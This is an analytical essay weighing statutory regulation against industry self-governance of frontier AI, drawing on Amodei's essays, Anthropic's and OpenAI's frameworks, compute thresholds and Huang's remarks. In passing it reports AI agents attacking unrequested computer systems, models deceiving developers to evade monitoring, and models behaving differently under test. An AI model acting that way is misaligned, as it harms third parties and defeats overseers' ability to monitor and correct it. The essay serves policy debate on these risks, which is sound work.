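# Should frontier AI be governed by law or by its own industry? The arguments of AI and chip company leaders

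## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. They write software, answer expert questions in many fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The heads of the few companies that build them, and of the firms that design the chips, disagree in public about who should make the safety rules. Some want statutory regulation, in which a legislature sets duties and a public authority enforces them with penalties. Others prefer self-governance, in which companies, alone or jointly, set and apply their own safety rules and can change them. They argue that markets and existing law can deal with the remaining risks while the industry grows.

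The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal written mainly for the US government, lists the four dangers at issue: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of research, which could make the other three worse. Not every executive accepts that all four are close, and some of the disagreement over rules comes from this.

### From company policy to ban

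At least five other arrangements lie between a company's private policy and an outright ban. They differ in who writes the rule, who checks compliance and what happens to a company that breaks the rule.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company, sometimes with outsiders it invites | Bad publicity, unhappy staff and customers |
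| Joint industry standard | Several companies together | Each company, or a body they set up | Criticism from the other companies |
| Commitment to a government | Companies and officials, by negotiation | Officials or auditors, as far as the deal allows | Political pressure, rarely a legal penalty |
| Liability after harm | Legislatures and judges, in general terms | A court, once a victim sues | Damages |
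| Transparency law | The legislature decides what companies disclose; the company writes its own safety rules | A public authority that receives the reports | Fines, but the model stays on the market |
| Pre-deployment approval | The legislature and an agency | Independent evaluators and the agency | Fines, a blocked release or a withdrawn model |
| Ban | The legislature, or states by treaty | Public inspectors | Closure of the project, fines, possibly prosecution |

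Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its in-house set of safety requirements for future models, is a company policy of this kind. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that a company can adapt a voluntary framework far more easily than a legislature can adapt a statute. This helps a company drop rules that turn out to be useless, but makes it just as easy to drop rules because they are expensive. Outside scrutiny helps somewhat, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's, though it does so voluntarily.

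In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also proposed a joint standard, in which each lab would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. A lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), Anthropic's response, publishes the company's own loss curve and discusses the measure's drawbacks. The aim is what Amodei calls pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Under Pachocki's proposal, each lab would make the promise individually, and nobody outside the labs could hold a lab to it. If a lab breaks a promise to a government, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, an official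 can at least object.

Liability needs no AI-specific rule. After a harm occurs, a court decides whether the company owes damages. Whoever was harmed has to trace the harm to the model and find a defendant able to pay, so liability works reasonably well for ordinary accidents but poorly for very large disasters. It can still cost a company more than many regulatory fines, so the arrangements do not form a steady scale from lenient to strict. Anthropic wants to keep liability alongside any new statute. Under its framework, complying with federal rules would not give a developer immunity under state law.

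Transparency laws give the state a role in governing AI but leave companies to write their own safety rules. California's SB 53 is an example. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty per violation is under 0.2% of that revenue. The act lists ten subjects the framework must cover but sets no level of safety for models, so a company could comply by writing a thin framework and following it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws passed in New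 York and Illinois. Congress could override all three through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter.

The executives disagree most sharply about pre-deployment approval. Amodei's template is the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Anthropic's draft is looser than that. It gives lawmakers several options, and under the main one an agency could act only on listed violations: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards running. The agency could then seek fines, a stop on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One suggested check on the agency would require it to go to court first. Unlike drug makers, which need approval for each drug, developers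 would not have to wait for a licence for each model.

A leader can also want a law without wanting a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

Real systems mix these arrangements. In the European Union, the law sets the duties, but a developer can show that it meets them by following a code of practice that the authorities have judged adequate. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), a developer that does not follow the code must prove compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information.

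### Drawing the line by computation

Lawmakers also have to decide which models a rule covers. The EU and California both use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^26 operations. The EU's is 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

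For a large language model of the standard design, the Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 arises because each parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text:

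6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than twice the European threshold and about a quarter of the Californian one. To reach the Californian threshold of 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on roughly 83 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which makes no difference here but could for a model close to the threshold.

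Later training counts in addition to the computation given by the formula. In Europe, the computation a developer uses to generate private synthetic data also counts, including for samples it discards. When a developer uses a larger model to teach a smaller one, a technique known as distillation, the computation that went into the larger model does not count. A small model could therefore gain much of a larger one's ability and still fall below the threshold.

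The bigger problem is that computation is only a proxy for ability, and it is becoming less accurate. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so they fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models, in remarks carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

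David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, has the opposite complaint. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP and argues that a 10^25 cutoff, a hundred times lower, would raise costs for smaller developers and give rich ones an advantage. The two sets of numbers may be compatible, because McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. But Sacks's worry about small firms hardly applies to Anthropic's June text, which would cover a developer only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

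### Danger, timing and knowledge

The executives' most quoted remarks concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overturn. Legislators have been working on much smaller risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. So an executive can doubt that AI threatens human survival and still find a catastrophic-risk law sensible, or fear extinction and find such a law irrelevant.

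The Collingridge dilemma helps explain why even worried people hesitated to legislate. It is named after David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology around 1980. A technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. People can take this as a reason either to wait or to hurry. Amodei used it to defend a middle course. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that dangers were coming but not what form they would take, so it supported transparency laws, which would gather evidence for more precise rules later. By June 2026 he thought the wait was over, writing that "now the risks are clearly here."

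The other argument goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held in the 1940s that no central planner could collect the knowledge needed to run an economy because it is scattered among the people acting in it. As Amodei applies this to regulation, officials often lack the information to weigh complicated tradeoffs, so their rules end up both ineffective and burdensome. He says that under a fixed list of safety requirements, 95% of the compliance effort would probably go to items of little importance, while some of the biggest risks would be missing from the list. As evidence, he says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own voluntary rules.

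This example doesn't fit the Hayekian case well, though. Insiders wrote those rules, with all the access that a regulator lacks, and they still guessed wrong. That looks more like Collingridge's problem than Hayek's. Hayek was also thinking of knowledge spread over millions of buyers and sellers, whereas a few companies hold the knowledge about frontier models. A statute can order them to disclose it, but it can't produce knowledge that nobody has yet.

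### Who is arguing, and on what evidence

Amodei and Jensen Huang have set out the two positions at greatest length. Huang co-founded Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, and led it until 12 November 2026, when he resigned as president, chief executive and board member. Nvidia announced that Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, had become interim chief executive and would keep her finance post while the board looks for a permanent successor. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that Huang resigned days after the board said it would investigate a personal relationship of his. The resignation had no evident link to AI policy. Huang made his arguments about regulation while he was chief executive, and they do not commit Kress to the same position.

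Besides these two, the participants include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Elon Musk founded xAI, which develops the Grok models. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, and Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, who also co-founded DeepMind, joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its consumer AI work. Lisa Su became chief executive of AMD, Nvidia's rival in chips, in 2014. Most of the proposals would place the duties on model developers. They would affect chip companies indirectly, through customers who train less or later.

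AI and chip company leaders explain their reasons most fully in essays, speeches and interviews, but all of them have a financial stake in the answer. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Stated estimates of existential risk are personal judgments and are less exact than they look, since two executives who both say "10%" may have different events or different decades in mind. Economic theory can show why a firm might spend too little on safety, but only under assumptions about competition and liability that may not fit this industry.

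Companies can fake their conduct less easily than their statements, but they control much of the record of what they do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could share its broad conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

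There is little experience with AI law so far. The European Commission gained the power to fine model developers only on 2 August 2026, and California's first annual summary of safety incidents is not due until 2027, so much of the evidence on binding rules comes from other industries with different products. Lobbying records show what a company is prepared to pay for. They can support a suspicion of regulatory capture, where regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage, but they cannot settle whether a rule is bad, because a company may back a good rule for selfish reasons.

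## The case for regulating frontier developers by law

Dario Amodei has made the case for binding law in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 and in three essays of June, September and November 2026. None of the four contains the whole argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Frontier models can, or soon will, help people cause mass deaths or enormous damage, and could cause them unaided if developers lose control.
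2. The size of the risk depends on what developers do: the safeguards they build, the care they take in training, and their willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong.
3. Sooner or later some developer will be careless, and one is enough.
4. The dangers are now specific enough for a legislature to aim at.
5. Outside testers can tell whether a model is too dangerous, and a public agency can work fast enough to act on what they find.
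6. The United States can slow its own companies somewhat without handing the lead to China.

The law should require every frontier developer to have its models tested, and the government should have the power to stop a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

Dario Amodei has warned about careless rivals since at least 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he told senators that even if Anthropic and other responsible developers managed the risks, "not every actor will behave responsibly." In November 2026 he wrote that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

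Amodei also believes that companies can influence each other by example. He uses "race to the top" to mean that a company with responsible practices can push its rivals to copy them. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these messages, the companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is a decent argument for self-governance, but the pressure works on companies that compete for the same safety-minded recruits and customers. A law has to reach the companies that don't care what those people think, because they can ignore that pressure.

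### How the argument changed

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the effective computing power used in training grew roughly 6- to 20-fold a year. Because of this pace, he concluded that Congress should set policy for the technology expected in two or three years. Anthropic had also spent six months working with biosecurity experts and found that its models could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably." Amodei saw a substantial risk that the models of 2025 or 2026 would fill in all of those steps unless developers added safeguards.

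He asked for much stricter rules than the transparency laws that Anthropic later supported. New models would have to pass safety tests at checkpoints during training and again before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, would oversee the tests. He told the senators that these requirements might slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown "may be a necessary outcome."

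This does not fit well with the account Amodei gave in a June 2026 essay, that the risks in 2023 and 2024 were too unclear for precise rules and Anthropic therefore settled on transparency. In fact, he first asked for pass-or-fail tests and then retreated to disclosure. The essay mentions his two public letters about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, and explains his mixed feelings about it by the danger of writing useless requirements into law. He had expressed a milder form of this doubt in his testimony, where he called the science of testing AI systems "in its infancy," well behind the testing of cars and aircraft, and asked for money to develop it. But in 2023 he wanted the binding rules and the research at the same time, whereas a year later he wanted the evidence before the rules.

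The delay looks worse in hindsight. His main evidence in the June essay is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says proved frontier AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He thought biological risks, the danger he had described in most detail in 2023, might soon follow. But he had also listed cyber misuse among the top priorities for testing in 2023, so a law based on that list would have covered it. Nobody could have written the content of the tests in 2023, however, and that is a better defence of waiting than the one he gives.

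He also reversed his view on timing. In June 2026 he wanted lawmakers to "design policies for the dangers that are emerging today" and prepare to tighten them quickly. Yet he says in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act, and that government measures at the time were at least a year out of step with AI. A law aimed at the dangers of June 2026 could easily take effect after those dangers had changed.

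### The June 2026 proposal

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework alongside the essay to turn this comparison into specific provisions. Amodei does not want heavier regulation of everything. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that he also suggests the Food and Drug Administration approve AI-discovered drugs faster.

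Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would test its models for the four listed dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research) and publish a summary of the results. It would make one officer accountable for its own safety framework and certify to an agency each year that it had complied. At least every six months, it would publish a risk report on the danger that remained after its safeguards. The report would have to cover models used only internally if they were substantially riskier than the ones the company sells. Any release materially more capable than the company's earlier models, or with materially weaker safeguards, would need its own system card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits and test results.

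Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the risk report without redactions, work with the most capable models and question the staff. It would then publish a review, including its view on whether the company's redactions were fair and any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. The company generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. Anthropic expects some companies to look for lenient evaluators. To counter this, it suggests that the government rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning, and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases.

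The security duties cover theft by outsiders and by the company's own staff. Developers would have to hire or train people to attack their defences (penetration testing), then tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and how far repairs had progressed. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California. These incidents include theft of model weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run the model), loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

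A developer that skipped an evaluation or hid an incident would face civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with its worldwide revenue. These penalties would threaten a company of Anthropic's size much more than California's, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The law would also forbid knowingly false or misleading statements about compliance and protect employees who report dangers.

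The framework is more cautious than the essay about the power to block a model, partly because Amodei worries that AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Several of the suggested limits on the agency therefore guard against political abuse. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike and could not favour or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to its evaluations or its models' dangerous abilities. Developers could challenge a decision through fast-tracked judicial review. The agency could impose a temporary order in an emergency, but the order would lapse unless a court upheld it.

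Limiting the agency to listed violations would also prevent it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The company or the evaluator would have to find the danger first. If an honest, qualified evaluator with plenty of time and access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, government experts who disagreed would have no grounds to stop it. This limit guards against vindictive officials, but it makes the choice of evaluator the most important decision in the scheme.

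### From testing models to slowing them down

In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the strongest AI systems might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules. In July, staff at several AI companies published an open letter asking for the means to deliberately slow frontier AI development. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed the letter and Anthropic endorsed it.

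In September, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing down in earnest. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

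He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can verify any promise to slow down. He cites bank supervision, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements of this kind between competitors are legally difficult.
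- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially because Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei's November essay partly answers that objection because it sets out five principles for legislation.

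Three of the five extend earlier requests. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. In June the remedies had applied to deployment. According to the passages in Stanton, the government would also be able to stop a company from training a model or using it in-house, as well as from selling it, under a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." If the main fear is AI that speeds up the creation of stronger AI, a check at the point of sale comes too late, because the dangerous use happens inside the laboratory.

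Another principle is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei sees self-improvement as a range. At one end, companies have for years used models for dull jobs such as making chip operations more efficient, which he considers harmless. At the other end, models build their successors, which build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI can't do this yet but may be able to before long, and that no company should let it. To draw a line between the two, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a much stronger model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

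If a company finished such a model on 1 March, a 90-day wait would keep it from using the model to develop a successor until 30 May. Until then, its researchers could keep using the previous model, and this rule would not stop the company from selling the new one. The rule's effect would depend heavily on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities." A company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the wait, unless the law compared each model with one from several months earlier.

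The last principle, a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry, is the most ambitious. Amodei's preferred method is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels until safety and security have improved to match. This method depends on measuring capabilities as well as safety and security.

### Federal and state law

Amodei wants federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces passages in which Amodei recalls fighting a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without putting any federal law in their place. Under Anthropic's framework, Congress should displace state law only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then only for the specific functions it takes over, such as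 licensing evaluators.

Many in Washington take the opposite view, that federal law should override state law. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law is worth having only if it unifies the rules and overrides the states, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The patchwork argument is strong for a small firm selling software in fifty states, but weaker for frontier developers, because so far only a few states have passed safety laws, the laws are similar, and the companies they bind have hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A federal minimum that states could exceed would also keep state protections in force if federal regulation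 turned out weak or late.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI published a rival plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), eight days before Amodei's June essay. OpenAI confirms in its announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), that the plan is its own work. The company agrees with much of Amodei's case. It wants a federal statute and yearly outside audits, lists recursive self-improvement among the gravest risks, and holds that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what should happen after a bad test result.

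| | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evaluator | An independent body, possibly licensed; later perhaps a government agency | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Timing | Regularly, starting within six months of the law's passage | Before public release of the most capable models |
| A finding of grave risk | An agency can seek fines, a stop on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model in use | The developer decides, then publishes the finding and its response |
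| No evaluation takes place | A violation | The developer may release without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline |
| State laws on frontier safety | Remain, unless federal law is at least as strong | Give way to the federal framework |

OpenAI's evaluation takes place before each major release, which is better timing than Anthropic's, but it can't stop a release. Anthropic's evaluation can lead to remedies, but the outside review follows a regular schedule and could come after customers have been using a model for months. A legislator could combine OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's remedies, and the testing principle in Amodei's November essay comes close to that.

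Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a clause-by-clause Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's text, concludes that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission works more like a well-funded government test team with a disclosure rule attached. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but fails for the worst ones, because publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release and damages awarded afterwards don't undo a catastrophe. The deadline adds to the problem, because the busier the agency is, the more models reach the public without its verdict. Khan would instead give an overloaded agency a limited extension. Khan does see real value in how OpenAI's design prevents any single official from blocking a company's access to its customers.

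OpenAI and the White House also disagree about which agency to use. OpenAI wants a civilian body, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House had just put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks.

### Can anyone test for this, and in time?

The weakest claim in Amodei's case is that reliable tests exist, and Anthropic partly concedes this. Its framework calls frontier AI evaluation a young discipline and says that a mature supply of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Khan goes further, arguing that there are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and that the methods remain unsettled even for cyber and biological capability. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop these methods with the companies being tested,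 using measurements those companies supply. Khan points out that whoever designs the measure of self-improvement in effect decides what counts as dangerous.

Aircraft inspectors can load a wing until it breaks, but nobody has an equivalent test for a model that may behave differently when it detects one. Anthropic's framework also puts no number on "significant risk of catastrophic harm", so evaluators would be giving an informed opinion, and two careful teams could reach opposite ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a response from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the current science. Lifland still wants the government to have the blocking power, because the alternative is to let companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. This seems right, but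 it turns the case for law into an argument about who should make an uncertain decision, and the aviation comparison implies more precision than anyone can deliver.

The precedents Khan gives suggest that a regulator may struggle to keep up. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. A House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan doubts that computing costs will be the obstacle, since running tests is cheap compared with training, but expects trouble hiring experts, because the labs pay far more. Since there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could carry out the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner than a new industry of private assessors could form.

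Khan also worries that Congress could override state rules before the federal ones work. A bill can override state law the day it takes effect, but developing test methods and training assessors takes years. Amodei's floor avoids this gap, while OpenAI's preemption could create it, although OpenAI says the comprehensive federal framework should be in place first.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have promised AI legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

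### China, and the argument for going further

Amodei's answer to the China objection has hardly changed since 2023, when he told senators that controls on the AI supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies." Those controls included protecting trained models from theft. To protect America's lead, he also called in 2026 for blocking Chinese companies' remote access to data centres and cracking down on distillation. He backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, three chip-control bills in Congress.

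In the September essay he puts a ceiling on the slowdown. As Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises it, the democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. Write L for that lead and S for the extra time that safety research needs, both in months. Slowing down at home is enough only if

S ≤ L

Export controls therefore do safety work in Amodei's scheme, because they are supposed to lengthen L.

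Critics dispute both sides of the inequality. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial, but a lead in chips is not the same as a lead in models. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* denies that the controls have locked in an American advantage. Bauschard doubts that L is a single quantity, because one country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and working installations. Bauschard adds that a large American lead could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the lead became permanent. If so, lengthening L carries a danger that Amodei's inequality leaves out.

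Bauschard also accuses Amodei, less fairly, of warning that AI may escape human control and then treating it as an obedient weapon when China comes up. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei fears both that Chinese projects will lose control of their systems and that, if they don't, they will be able to dominate the democracies militarily.

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, and in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small." Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, believes that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. If he is right, domestic law can't be enough, however well Congress writes it, and an agreement with China is necessary. Coordination with authoritarian governments was one of Amodei's three steps in September.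 In November he said little about it, and the five principles are all domestic.

Lifland supports the risk assessments, the mandatory tests and the embedded evaluators, and likes the idea of a waiting period, but finds 60 to 90 days too short. In the group's model, the waiting period delays full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Those figures generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. They are also very uncertain and depend on the group's own view of how fast AI would improve itself. Still, a delay of roughly this size is plausible, because the company loses only the extra speed that the newest model would have added and keeps using its predecessor in the meantime. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies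 may use for AI research, a limit that an inspector could check without judging how dangerous a model is.

His larger proposal is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. That fallback is close to what Amodei recommends now, but the two disagree about whether to try the pause first.

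Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that safe development is possible more than he argues for it. Amodei lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has reason to take the benefits seriously, but they count against any slowdown, including his own.

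Amodei also argues that the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 would have left researchers with little to study, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares it to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. That was a good reason to keep going in 2023, but it no longer supports his position, because researchers could study the same models during a full pause and would have longer to do it. His case against pausing now rests mainly on China and on the harm of delaying the benefits.

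## The case that regulation should follow the industry's growth

On 15 September 2026, three days after publishing his essay on slowing down, Amodei defended it at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Later in the same keynote, Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, said: "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, interviewed both men, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. Benioff later said that the labs can set their own pace but must answer for what they do.

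Many people who oppose a frontier AI statute are making different claims from Huang's, though they often sound as if they agree with his sentence. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others.

### No law, product law or later law

The boldest claim is that existing law is enough, so Congress doesn't need to act. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for more AI regulation and said that criminal and civil law could handle the concerns, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm funds AI startups, had similarly argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that most of the bad things people might do with AI are already crimes.

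Others argue that law should govern products and uses, not models. Huang made this argument on 17 September at an AI meeting King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland. Someone who holds this view can want a lot of regulation, such as strict approval for software that reads X-rays, and still reject every duty in Anthropic's framework.

Another argument is that lawmakers should wait until the industry has grown and its harms are known. In an August 2024 article for *The Economist*, Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, then chief executive of Spotify, accepted rules against known harms but said that rules against theoretical ones would stifle a young technology. Trump, in a post that Hong quotes, spoke only of growth, saying he was "not going to stifle growth" of something he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

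These views are hard to hold together. If existing law is enough, there is nothing to wait for, and anyone who says "not yet" has conceded that frontier AI may need its own law some day. 财联社's *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026), a Chinese wire report, places David Sacks and House Speaker Mike Johnson on Huang's side because both say that AI companies should mainly manage safety themselves. But a law can give companies that role. California's transparency law, for example, leaves them to write their own safety rules.

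Huang has taken most of these positions himself. In January 2023, at a supercomputer event in Stockholm, he urged new laws and engineering standards for safe AI (Fierce Electronics, *Nvidia chief urges laws, standards for safe AI*). On 16 June 2026 he still saw a need for some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*). His flat rejection at Dreamforce followed three months later. Two days after that, in Scotland, he accepted that governments may sometimes need a new law, which they should then add to existing ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). In a CBS interview broadcast on 20 September, he wanted governments to apply existing law before rushing into new rules, and on 23 September, on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, he said he did not oppose regulation as such.

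So the Dreamforce line is the outlier, even though it made the headlines. Across his September remarks, he argues roughly that governments should enforce existing laws, regulate products, and add a law when a deployment goes wrong. His claim is about when to add laws, and he treats harm as the signal to act.

### Huang's argument

At Dreamforce, Huang argued that AI is a complicated computing system, made up of hardware and software that people have built. He rejected the idea, put forward by at least one OpenAI safety researcher, that AI is a kind of alien mind. From this he concluded that safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report.

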